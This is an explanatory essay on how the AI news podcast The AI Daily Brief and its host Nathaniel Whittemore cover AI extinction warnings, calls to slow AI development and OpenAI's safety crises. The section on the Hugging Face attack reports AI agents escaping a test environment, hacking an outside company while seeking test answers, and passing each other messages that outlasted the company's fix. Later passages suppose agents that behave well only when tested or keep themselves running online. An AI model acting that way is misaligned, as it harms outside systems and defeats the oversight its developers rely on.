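# How The AI Daily Brief covers AI risk and the dispute between doomers and accelerationists

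## What is The AI Daily Brief, and what dispute was it reporting on?

The AI Daily Brief is a podcast of news and analysis about artificial intelligence (AI). Its host is Nathaniel Whittemore, an entrepreneur who goes by NLW on the show and also runs a company that helps businesses adopt AI. He started the podcast in April 2023 as The AI Breakdown and now releases six episodes a week. That spring, researchers and executives had begun to argue in public over whether AI could wipe out humanity and whether anyone should slow it down. Whittemore has covered the dispute ever since, for an audience that his advertisers treat mainly as business people.

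### The host and the show

In McKinsey's *Keeping up with AI and deploying it as it evolves*, Whittemore told Erik Roth, a senior partner at the consulting firm, that he has never had "the journalist tag" because "I've always viewed myself primarily as a builder–operator". According to Amazon Music's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*, he edited a channel on social entrepreneurship early in his career, then became a principal at Learn Capital, which focuses on education technology, and became interested in cryptocurrency in 2017. He worked with FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022, and created The Breakdown, a daily crypto news show.

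The AI show began as a companion to that one. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, dates its start to 4 April 2023, thirteen days after an open letter called on AI companies to pause their largest training runs. Whittemore changed the name some time before 31 July 2024, when Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* (2024) introduced him as the host of The AI Daily Brief. The exact date and the reason are uncertain. The old title tied the show to a crypto program, and that link may have become a poor fit as the AI audience grew.

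By that July he had made more than 300 episodes. Two directories give later, undated counts of 919 (Rephonic's *The AI Daily Brief*) and 965 (Podder's *The AI Daily Brief*). At six shows a week, the 46-episode difference is less than eight weeks of work, so the directories probably took their counts at different times. The archive now likely holds around a thousand episodes.

A weekday episode combines a few short headlines with one longer analysis. On 1 September 2026, for example, Whittemore's main segment covered OpenClaw 2.0, a workspace that people share with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). His headlines included alarm over a cyber model without guardrails, changes to the alignment and security practices of the AI company Anthropic, OpenAI's advertising revenue and the politics of data centers. That episode ran 26 minutes, and the other five he released between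 27 August and 2 September ran from 28 to 34 minutes.

Weekend episodes have a looser format. The Saturday episode in that run was a lesson on how to start coding with AI, and its description mentions no headlines. Whittemore's May 2026 descriptions for *The AI Daily Brief* include a week-in-review and a "weekend long-read", in which he argued from first principles that better AI doesn't have to mean less human work.

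He chooses the stories himself. He told Roth that he reviews more or less everything that happens in AI, including what he leaves out of the show, and that he does not think any outside pitch has ever made it onto the show. So if the show doesn't mention a safety warning or a resignation, he has probably seen it and decided not to cover it.

The show's description still mentions AI safety. The topics it lists range from creative tools and disruption at work to the "philosophical, ethical and practical questions of advanced general intelligence, alignment and x-risk" (existential risk). But this is weak evidence of what Whittemore covers today. The description also refers to "new tools like Midjourney and ChatGPT", which were new in 2023, so he has probably changed it little since the early days.

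Amazon Music's more pointed blurb expresses the hope that the podcast will dispel "fearmongering", then calls the show "neither for nor against AI". Those aims are hard to reconcile, since a person who finds the extinction warnings sound would not call them fearmongering. But the blurb may refer to other fears, and it is not clear that Whittemore wrote it.

### Who listens, and who pays

There is no reliable public figure for the podcast's audience. The publication Every called it "top-ranked" on the technology charts in 2024, but a chart position doesn't show how many people listen, and Podder shows its listener estimate only to paying users. Whittemore regularly surveys AI usage and publishes the results, but the people who respond are the podcast's more enthusiastic listeners and don't represent the whole audience.

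The advertising gives a better idea of who is listening, or at least of who the advertisers think is listening. BuySellAds' *AI Audience*, a marketplace page for ad buyers, groups the show with other AI media and offers access to "early-adopters looking to incorporate AI across their organization". The sponsors fit that description. In late August and early September 2026 they included:

- KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, promoting research on how the most effective users of AI work with it
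- Rackspace Technology, offering to build and run a company's "full enterprise AI stack"
- Blitzy, which promises to speed up enterprise software development fivefold
- Section, which sells "workforce transformation and ROI" (return on investment)

Other sponsors that year sold compliance software, business banking, meeting notes and always-on agents. A few would suit a private individual, but most of the pitches make sense only to someone with a budget or a team. Whittemore also sells an ad-free feed for $2.99 a month.

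He advertises his own products too. His company, Superintelligent, started in 2023 as a platform for teaching people to use AI tools and has since moved toward planning for large firms. Its main product is an "agent readiness audit". According to AI Engineer's *Superintelligent*, voice agents interview a client's employees about their work, and the software recommends places to use AI. The show's sponsor list included an advertisement for the audit in May 2026. Whittemore spoke openly to Roth about the link. He called the podcast and Superintelligent "two totally independent companies" but said they have "a very symbiotic relationship", because the podcast brings Superintelligent potential customers and builds its credibility.

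It is less clear who owns the training business. In May 2026 Whittemore was promoting an "AI Executive Catch-Up Program" from AIDB Training, whose name uses the podcast's initials. By late August he was promoting a course named "Executive Agent Leadership", whose sign-up page is on Superintelligent's domain. Superintelligent probably runs the training under the podcast's brand, but the episode descriptions do not name a legal owner. Either way it is Whittemore's business, though he may share ownership with investors. Bee Partners' *Superintelligent*, an investor's portfolio page, puts the company's outside funding at $3 million.

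So Whittemore earns money when companies adopt AI, partly from his own listeners. A long pause in AI development would be bad for his business and for most of his sponsors. This does not show that he slants his coverage, since many people who work on AI for a living are frightened of it, including some who run the largest laboratories.

### The dispute

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Asteroids and engineered plagues are standard examples. The claim that AI is also an existential risk rests largely on the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

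"Doomer" is a label for someone who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe. It is often hostile, and many of the people it is applied to would rather talk about AI safety. An accelerationist thinks that AI should develop faster and that slowing it does more harm than good. Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement built on this view that became prominent in 2023. Its name is a play on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had put a lot of money and talent into AI safety.

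The worried side argues roughly that AI companies are openly trying to build systems that outdo humans at nearly everything, including AI research, and that a system that improves its own successors could quickly surpass its supervisors. They say nobody knows how to make sure that such a system has the goals we intend. If its goals differ from ours, it will have a reason to resist correction and the ability to do so, and we may not get a second attempt. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, brought the argument about self-improvement to a mass audience in The Sean Hannity Show's *The Superintelligence Question* (2026), where he also warned about the concentration of power.

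Accelerationists start from the harm that delaying AI would do. They say intelligence is behind nearly everything that has made human life longer and richer, so more of it will bring cures, cheap energy and growth, and people will die waiting for whatever we hold back. The investor Marc Andreessen made this case in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto of October 2023. Accelerationists regard predictions of catastrophe as speculation and think we learn to make a technology safe by building it and fixing what breaks. They also argue that restrictions would hand control to a few large companies, governments or China.

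People well outside the accelerationist camp share some of that last worry. Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?*, a September 2026 podcast episode with the technologist Harper Reed and John Borthwick, discussed the danger of regulatory capture, in which established firms use talk of safety to shape the rules and keep out competitors. This is a serious objection to particular laws, but it does little to answer the alignment argument, because a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

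Much of the disagreement is over speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. They differed mainly on the odds that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%. They also differed on how well such systems would treat us, and on how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on, including the need for an actual plan.

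Another question is whether anyone could slow down even if they wanted to. A pause binds only those who join it, and a company or country that stops alone may fall behind. In September 2026, *The end of the world is AI?*, from The Economist's daily podcast, included a segment on whether a pause is feasible. Someone can consistently believe that the danger is grave and that a pause would fail, and that person fits neither the "doomer" nor the "accelerationist" label.

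The word "doom" no longer refers only to extinction. In early May 2026, Whittemore released an episode titled "Is AI Doom Going Out of Style?" Going by his description, "doom" here meant mass unemployment. He cited a New York Times column by Ezra Klein against the idea of a job apocalypse, strong earnings at the software company Atlassian, and a shift in how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks about replacing workers. None of this concerns extinction, so counting search results for "doom" in the archive would mix two subjects.

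### How to study a daily podcast

The episode descriptions are the easiest record to use. They come from the show itself, are dated, and often state a position outright. The OpenClaw description, for instance, introduces its main claim with "NLW argues". The descriptions are good evidence of what Whittemore chose to cover and how he framed it, but at a few sentences each, they are too short to show much about how he argued. The one for 2 September 2026 lists growing concern about "opaque model reasoning" among the headlines, but doesn't indicate how long he spent on it or whether he shared the concern.

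The newsletter adds a little written material. Reletter's page *The AI Daily Brief* lists 286 free issues, each with written headlines and a link to the episode. There are far fewer issues than episodes, and in May 2026 Whittemore told listeners that the newsletter was "back", so it has gaps.

The arguments themselves are in the recordings and the transcripts that software makes from them. Automatic transcripts garble names and technical terms, but these errors are usually easy to spot. Whittemore often reads other people's posts and essays aloud, which is a harder problem because the software detects a single voice and attributes every word to him. If he reads out a post that mocks doomers in order to disagree with it, he appears in the transcript to be mocking doomers himself. A sentence is safely his only where the surrounding words show that he has finished reading. Long reads need particular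 care, since the essay may be his own or somebody else's.

Machine-written summaries make this worse because they omit the surrounding words. The app Snipd attaches "AI Snips" to The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026), an episode from October. One describes AI as having "broad usage but extremely narrow monetization", which suggests that the mass market may need better products. That could be Whittemore's conclusion, that of an analyst he was quoting, or the software's interpretation. Such summaries can help a researcher find the right part of a recording, but they are not evidence of what Whittemore thinks.

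## How has the show treated extinction warnings and calls to slow AI down?

Since early 2023, researchers and AI company staff have made three large public appeals about the dangers of advanced AI. Whittemore spent most of an episode on the latest, in July 2026, and criticized it at length before calling it a reason for optimism. His reaction to the first two is much harder to determine.

### The appeals of 2023

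On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. Elon Musk signed the letter along with a group of AI experts and industry executives, according to a Reuters report that Searls and Druckman (2023) quoted in *A Pause on AI?*, an episode of their own podcast. The signatories wanted the labs to use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but no leading lab paused.

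The podcast began after the pause letter came out, so Whittemore could not have covered its release. Podm8, a podcast directory, dates his first two regular episodes to 12 April. One was about whether the US government should have to review and license AI tools. The other explained AutoGPT, an early attempt to make GPT-4 pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. He therefore covered regulation from the start, but that episode's title is a question and doesn't show his answer. It is unclear whether any early episode discussed the letter.

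The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the second appeal, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most honored scientists, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

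The sentence was short enough that people who favored very different remedies could all sign it, and it included no demand to stop anything. Later that year President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The statement was probably one of several influences that helped make both politically possible. It is also unclear whether Whittemore covered the statement at the time.

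### The labs on AI that builds AI

By 2026 the companies were publishing warnings of their own. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic described how it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised the possibility that each version of the company's model Claude would build the next with no human involved. OpenAI had called self-improvement potentially dangerous the previous December, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

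Whittemore soon covered the subject in The AI Daily Brief's *What OpenAI and Anthropic Think Happens Next With AI*, released on 5 June 2026. Its description offers an account of how the two labs think about self-improvement and governance but gives no sign of his own position.

The episodes around it suggest that Whittemore didn't think this was the main story. He followed it with a five-minute briefing on what had mattered that week. In the description he listed three themes, none of which was self-improvement: the cost of running AI, a new feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the debate over who should own a share of AI companies. Days later OpenAI announced a new phase focused partly on automated AI research. In the description of his episode on the announcement, Whittemore wrote that "the bigger question" was whether AI was splitting into consumer products and work products.

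That may well matter more to someone choosing software this year. But automated research is central to the fear of losing control of AI, and within two months more than a thousand lab employees signed a letter about it. The recordings may emphasize automated research more than the descriptions do.

### Pacing the Frontier

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026. Its signatories reasoned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, so society might need to buy time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to work with other countries to help create the technology and institutions for deliberately slowing the most advanced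 work. They wanted the ability to slow AI development if that became necessary, and did not ask for a pause, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

All 1,134 people who signed on the first day worked at companies building the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Of these, 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir posted in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The software developer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August. Clark noted in his newsletter that the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had signed, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

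Whittemore dropped his plan to run a prerecorded show on 29 July and instead recorded the episode *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The title overstates the request, but he read the whole statement aloud, so listeners could judge for themselves.

However, listeners heard an objection before they heard the letter. Whittemore first covered a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He read out a post by the programmer Harrison Kinsley, who accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a small group to decide who gets access to intelligence. Whittemore then told listeners to keep that thought in mind when he got to "Pacing the Frontier".

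He dealt with the safety advocates briefly. They had "jumped all over it as confirmation of everything they've ever said", he remarked, before quoting David Krueger, who thought the sight of so many employees begging for help should be a wake-up call. He also quoted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who found the letter too mild. Then he read a long run of objections from other people:

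- Steven Sinofsky, an investor, told the signatories to quit if they thought their work was wrong.
- Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow themselves down, and that asking for limits on the whole sector made fears of regulatory capture more credible.
- Christian Catalini of MIT asked why China would wait if the US labs slowed down.
- A lawyer who posts as Prinz was surprised that people who had objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic now wanted to give it more control over AI.

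Whittemore responded most warmly to Prinz's point, calling it "one of the most gobsmacking points to me". He described US AI policy as the work of a few officials and the president's mood at any given moment, and said it was naive to expect thoughtful technical debate from them. He warned that "once power is handed to the government, it does not come back", but accepted that the risk might be worth taking, since perhaps only a government can organize international cooperation.

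He also complained about how the letter would sound to the public. He told listeners that the signatories used "competitive pressure" to mean a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. But he expected the public to hear that the labs didn't want to stop making money while their rivals still were. He argued that most people will accept building something so risky only if the benefits greatly outweigh the risks.

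Whittemore may be right about the public, but he is criticizing the letter's wording, which doesn't show that its request is wrong. He hardly discussed whether automated research could advance faster than humans can control it, and everything else in the letter depends on that claim.

He also asked why Amodei and Sam Altman had not written a joint statement with their first thoughts on when slowing down would be necessary, set a date for further talks, and recruited the few other people who run leading labs. "Frankly, it just reads as not serious", he concluded. This is probably his best criticism, and it is surprisingly close to Soares's view, since both thought the letter required too little of its signatories.

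Whittemore turned to its defenders only after that. He quoted Dean Ball of OpenAI, who did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Whittemore compared such planning to preparing a boat for a 50% chance of a storm. He rejected the charge that the signatories were showing off their virtue. He suggested they had appealed to Washington because no slowdown can work without China and the labs cannot negotiate with China themselves, and he thought they should have stated that reason plainly.

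### Is the debate a reason for optimism?

Whittemore ended the AI Daily Brief episode by arguing that the letter was good news. He said he had never found it realistic that people would end up "waking up one day to have completely lost control", as earlier talk of existential risk had suggested, because he expected alarming events along the way to make more and more people pay attention. He thought this was happening in 2026. Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had alarmed Washington, and politicians had produced many AI bills, good or bad. Now the labs' own staff were asking for a way to slow down. In his view, letters like this "significantly decrease the chance that the worst scenarios come to pass".

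He supported the argument with a comparison to financial markets, saying that a catastrophic AI bubble is less likely to form because so many investors are watching for signs of one. Whittemore had made the same case earlier that month in an episode on market "freakouts".

Later events support part of this. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies, which Whittemore considered a major cause of the letter. Officials also reacted. The show notes for *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, link to a letter to OpenAI from state attorneys general and a request for a briefing from the House Committee on Homeland Security. On 3 September, state legislators called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative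 Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Their statement is weaker evidence of an awakening because they were already the leading sponsors of AI safety laws in their states.

The larger difficulty is that people can recognize a danger and still fail to stop. The letter's signatories were worried about this, and said that competition kept them from acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as Whittemore had earlier in his episode. More attention doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone involved already understands the situation. Solving it takes an agreement that each side can check and enforce, and the signatories were asking for help in building one.

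The comparison with bubbles fails at the same point. An investor who fears a bubble can protect herself by selling, which also lowers the price a little. A lab that slows down because it fears losing control bears the whole disadvantage, while its rivals carry on. Even in markets, loud warnings have not been enough to stop a bubble. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, worried publicly about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, but technology stocks kept rising until March 2000.

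Whittemore's argument also relies on danger arriving in stages, through failures that people notice and can recover from. The summer's incidents were like that, but by his own account, OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment unnoticed, and a more capable system might do more damage before anyone noticed. If alarm makes disaster less likely, some of the credit belongs to the people who raised it in 2023, when much less had gone wrong. A listener who stops worrying after hearing that the debate is going well no longer contributes to the attention Whittemore is counting on.

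So there is good reason to think an unforeseen disaster has become less likely. That is some comfort, but it falls well short of the "immense optimism" he recommended.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The people asking for a slowdown changed over time. An outside nonprofit organized the pause letter, and the lab leaders who signed the extinction statement two months later made no commitments. In 2026 the labs' own scientists asked for a way to slow down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed them. Altman, whom Axios called a leading proponent of acceleration, had said after the hack that the industry might have to pace its development.

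The request had also become milder. The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months, whereas the 2026 signatories set no date and named no event that would trigger a slowdown. Supporting the option to slow down is much easier than supporting a pause, especially for someone who thinks AI will do a lot of good.

Whittemore's own view seems to have changed less. In July he presented the letter as evidence that he had been right to expect people to react in time, and didn't say he had been converted to the case for slowing down. He was recalling his 2023 views three years later, and may have made them sound tidier than they were. He also continued to see drawbacks to slowing down. In a May 2026 episode on unequal access to the best models, he covered how slowing data center construction could make the inequality worse.

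Whittemore welcomed even the July letter only "begrudgingly", as a sign that people were paying attention. In the July episode, he faulted Amodei and Altman for not explaining when a slowdown would be justified, and he didn't offer an answer of his own. Amodei published an essay on pacing that September, but it is unclear whether the show responded to it.

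## How has the show explained safety conflicts and failures at OpenAI?

OpenAI has had three public crises over safety or oversight since the podcast began. Its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the two leaders of its Superalignment team resigned in May 2024, and in July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Whittemore framed Altman's firing as a matter of poor communication and betrayal. He dealt with safety much more directly in 2026, when he used the hack to argue that safeguards should be based on observed failures.

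### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday, 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members, but gave no examples. The board ran a nonprofit that controlled the company and had a declared duty to humanity, not to investors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* listed the board's six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors. The outside directors were Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the website Quora, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever sided with them, which gave them a majority.

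Their decision lasted less than a week. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, and on 20 November Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman came back, and Toner and McCauley left the board. The directors who replaced the old board were "more business-minded", according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

Because the board had explained so little, outsiders came up with theories, and Columbia Journalism Review described two. One was that OpenAI had made an alarming research breakthrough, called Q*, and that the board fired Altman over it or over his secrecy about it. Several sources later played this down. The other was that the directors had simply fallen out, with Toner at the center of the quarrel.

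Whittemore released a breaking-news episode on the firing, and its description cited failures of communication with the board. That was close to the board's own statement, and outsiders knew little else then. His description of another episode, "What Really Happened at OpenAI", begins "Backstabbing. Ambition. Betrayal." So he first presented the crisis as a governance problem, and then as a power struggle. But an opening like that is meant to attract listeners, and he may have taken the safety theories seriously in the recording.

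Later evidence mostly supports him. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo he had written for the outside directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, which is close to backstabbing.

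But safety was part of the story too. Toner told The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. The board was supposed to be able to stop OpenAI if its technology became dangerous, and it could not do that job if the directors couldn't trust what the chief executive told them, even if no current product worried them. A listener who came away from The AI Daily Brief thinking about ambition and betrayal would have had the personalities about right, but could easily have missed why the quarrel mattered outside the company.

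A failure of governance is the best of the three explanations because it covers both the lying that Sutskever alleged and the board's inability to enforce its decision. Fortune (2024) argued that events after Sutskever's departure the following May "appeared to confirm the board’s initial suspicions". Its first example was an accusation by Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever.

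### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and by the end of that week OpenAI had dissolved the team.

Sutskever left without a public complaint. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a personally meaningful project, which turned out to be a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike at first gave no reason. A forum post that followed the news, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, called the reasons "unclear (as usual when safety people leave OpenAI)". Vox partly explained the usual silence that same week, reporting that OpenAI had required departing staff to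 promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement.

On Friday, 17 May, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment. He added that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Altman replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

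It is unclear how much weight Whittemore gave these reasons that week. Anything he recorded before Friday could not have included them, so it would be unfair to fault an early episode for treating the resignations as a mystery.

Whittemore's description of a later episode, *OpenAI Has More High Profile Executive Departures*, is more informative. By August 2024, John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over alignment work from Leike, had also left, as had Peter Deng, a product executive. Whittemore presented the changes as raising questions about "the company's future direction and stability", and mentioned Musk's lawsuit and competition from Microsoft. He did not mention safety, and he listed Brockman among the "exits", although Brockman had announced only a sabbatical and returned that November.

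Fortune (2024) covered the same departures differently later that month. It interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring and believed that resignations had gutted the group working on catastrophic risks from future AI. Besides Sutskever and Leike, the magazine named eight researchers who had left, including Schulman.

Whittemore's business framing was still reasonable. Schulman moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but he said he was not leaving because of a lack of support at OpenAI. Platformer reported that most of the remaining employees seemed content. Anyone whose company depended on OpenAI's products also had a good reason to care about its stability. But later events supported Leike's concerns more than the worry about the business. OpenAI survived the departures and kept growing, while security and monitoring, two areas where Leike had wanted more work,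 turned out to be serious weaknesses in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large website where developers share AI models and data. PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026) reported that nobody had told them to do this. The agents were looking for the answers to a test, according to Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents with their agents.

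At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton traced the trouble back to early May, when agents in training faced security tasks they could not solve within the rules. The agents began leaving each other messages, first asking for help and later sharing discoveries and dividing up work. By early July OpenAI thought it had stopped this, but the agents found another way to communicate. Wallace's explanation was that training rewards models for working quickly, which can teach them to cheat.

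Whittemore discussed the talk at length in The AI Daily Brief's *The Right Way to Worry About AI* (7 August 2026). He read out a summary by the journalist Sharon Goldman, then a series of questions from someone who posts as Fleeting Bits. They asked whether OpenAI had seen such behavior before and kept quiet about it, and whether it had failed to monitor its training runs because of the cost or because its safety team was too small. Fleeting Bits thought these questions showed a need for regulation.

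Whittemore told listeners that the hack was "not ultimately dangerous in itself". He said weak guardrails or human mistakes might explain some of it, but he thought the agents' ability to coordinate changed how people should think about giving them access to systems. He was not "freaking out", he explained, because OpenAI had described the incident in detail and researchers, journalists and politicians were discussing what to do, a conversation he said "was supposed to happen".

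Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, gave a harsher explanation on Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She argued that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the incident. She said talk of rogue machines helps the company by making its models seem powerful and shifting blame away from the people who ran the test.

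Khlaaf is probably right that better containment would have stopped this attack, but that doesn't make the agents' behavior unimportant. A company that relies on containment needs to know how hard its agents will try to get past it, and these agents tried for weeks. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, had already called arguments that dismiss such incidents "invitations to stop thinking about AI".

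Whittemore's account allows for both explanations. He returned to the incident on 27 August in "How We Deal With Rogue AI", promising in the episode description to examine "why oversight failed". But he was too generous to OpenAI when he treated its openness as a sign that the system was working, because OpenAI chose what to disclose and left out exactly what Fleeting Bits had asked about.

In 2023 the outside directors at least had the power to demand answers. Toner was still working on the problem in August 2026, but from outside the company. She spoke on a panel about how governments should respond, which the think tank CSIS released as *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*.

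### Learning from failures

In his description of the 27 August episode, Whittemore argued that effective safeguards must evolve "from observed problems rather than imagined futures".

There are good reasons for this view. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and regulators changed the rules afterward. People who try to foresee every danger tend to guard against the wrong ones, and each useless rule makes the next rule harder to pass. A real failure also gives engineers a specific problem to fix. Few people in 2023 could have specified a test for agents that recruit each other through leftover messages, but any lab can write one now.

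Failures also change behavior, which theory rarely does. OpenAI's speakers told the Black Hat audience that the company was "consciously slowing down research" to improve its security and greatly expanding the monitoring of its agents, steps that years of papers about hypothetical escapes had not brought about.

Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, wants something similar, but with penalties. He told Brangham (2026) in a PBS interview that companies should have to follow evolving best practices, including monitoring their agents and securing their test environments, and should face criminal liability if they ignore these practices and cause harm. This would fix a weakness in Whittemore's argument, since seeing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve it. OpenAI, for example, noticed its agents' messages but only later noticed that its remedy had failed.

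The more basic objection is that some failures may allow no second attempt. Air safety could improve crash by crash because each crash left the investigators alive and the other planes under control. If an AI system escaped for good, or helped someone start a pandemic, we might not be able to apply the lesson. The University of Copenhagen raised a modest version of this worry in a notice about an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, saying that escaped agents might keep themselves running on computers across the internet.

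Whittemore covered this side on 7 August, when he read out a long post by an OpenAI employee known as Rune. Rune considered the damage so far entirely acceptable but feared that such agents could come to spread like infections, and that the harm they could do would grow with their intelligence. Whittemore also quoted Theo Jaffe, who described himself as about as opposed to regulation as anyone but thought people had to act early where the upside was limited and the downside unlimited.

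Whittemore answered in the same episode, as he had when discussing the lab employees' letter in July, that smaller failures will alarm people into acting before the large ones arrive. However, we learn only about the systems we catch failing. A more capable agent might behave well whenever it detected a test, and its developers would then see fewer problems and have more reason to relax. Even OpenAI's agents kept exchanging messages after the company believed it had stopped them.

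People who run dangerous experiments also don't usually wait for a disaster before taking precautions. Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because they could not risk finding out by trying. Whittemore himself covered a recent example on 7 August. Scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and they deliberately left viruses that could harm humans out of the model's training data. They were guarding against an imagined future, and not doing so would have been reckless.

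OpenAI's hacking test had a similar purpose. Labs run such tests to find out whether a model could do serious damage before anyone uses it that way. So the failure Whittemore wants us to learn from came to light partly because people had worried about something that had not happened yet. He is right that safeguards should improve with experience, but his "rather than" is too strong, and "as well as" would have been much easier to defend.

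## Where does the host stand between the two camps, and how much of the show is about safety?

Whittemore shares the accelerationists' distrust of government power, but he agrees with many safety advocates that somebody should plan for a slowdown. He seems to expect people to notice the danger in time. In the second half of August 2026, two of his 16 episodes were mainly about safety or regulation, and most of the others were about choosing and using AI tools.

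### His own position

It is unclear whether Whittemore has ever put a number on the risk of extinction, or whether he accepts the label "doomer" or "accelerationist". When he called himself a "builder–operator" to Roth, he was describing his work, not his view of the danger. His clearest statements about safety come from a single month, 29 July to 27 August 2026.

On 29 July the host said he had never found it realistic that people would wake up one day to find they had lost control. That claim is about how a disaster would happen and doesn't show how likely one is.

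In the same episode, Whittemore was wary of giving the government more power. Three weeks later he sounded more hopeful. In his description of "The AI Backlash Is Getting Stupider. But Also Smarter." (19 August), he asked whether the debate was "finally creating room for concrete standards instead of blanket bans". His examples were a viral advertisement from the drinks company Liquid Death, Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro's strict new data center rules, and a voluntary pause in training at OpenAI. The word "finally" suggests he had wanted such standards for a while. On 27 August he added that safeguards should be based on observed problems.

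These statements are compatible, so he probably didn't change his mind that month. But they don't settle who would enforce a standard, and a standard matters only if somebody can make companies follow it. An industry body can expel a lab that breaks the rules, but the lab can carry on training models. A government can fine the lab or shut the project down, but Whittemore is reluctant to give it that power. The industry route was already in trouble, as he reported in his 28 August headlines that a proposed self-regulatory body had stalled.

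His view of effective accelerationism as a movement is also unclear. He shares its worry about concentrated power, but he defended planning for a slowdown, which a committed accelerationist would see as a step toward stopping. On 17 August he also covered a comment by Amodei that the strongest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the enormous benefits they promised. That criticism is awkward for accelerationists because their case depends on those benefits.

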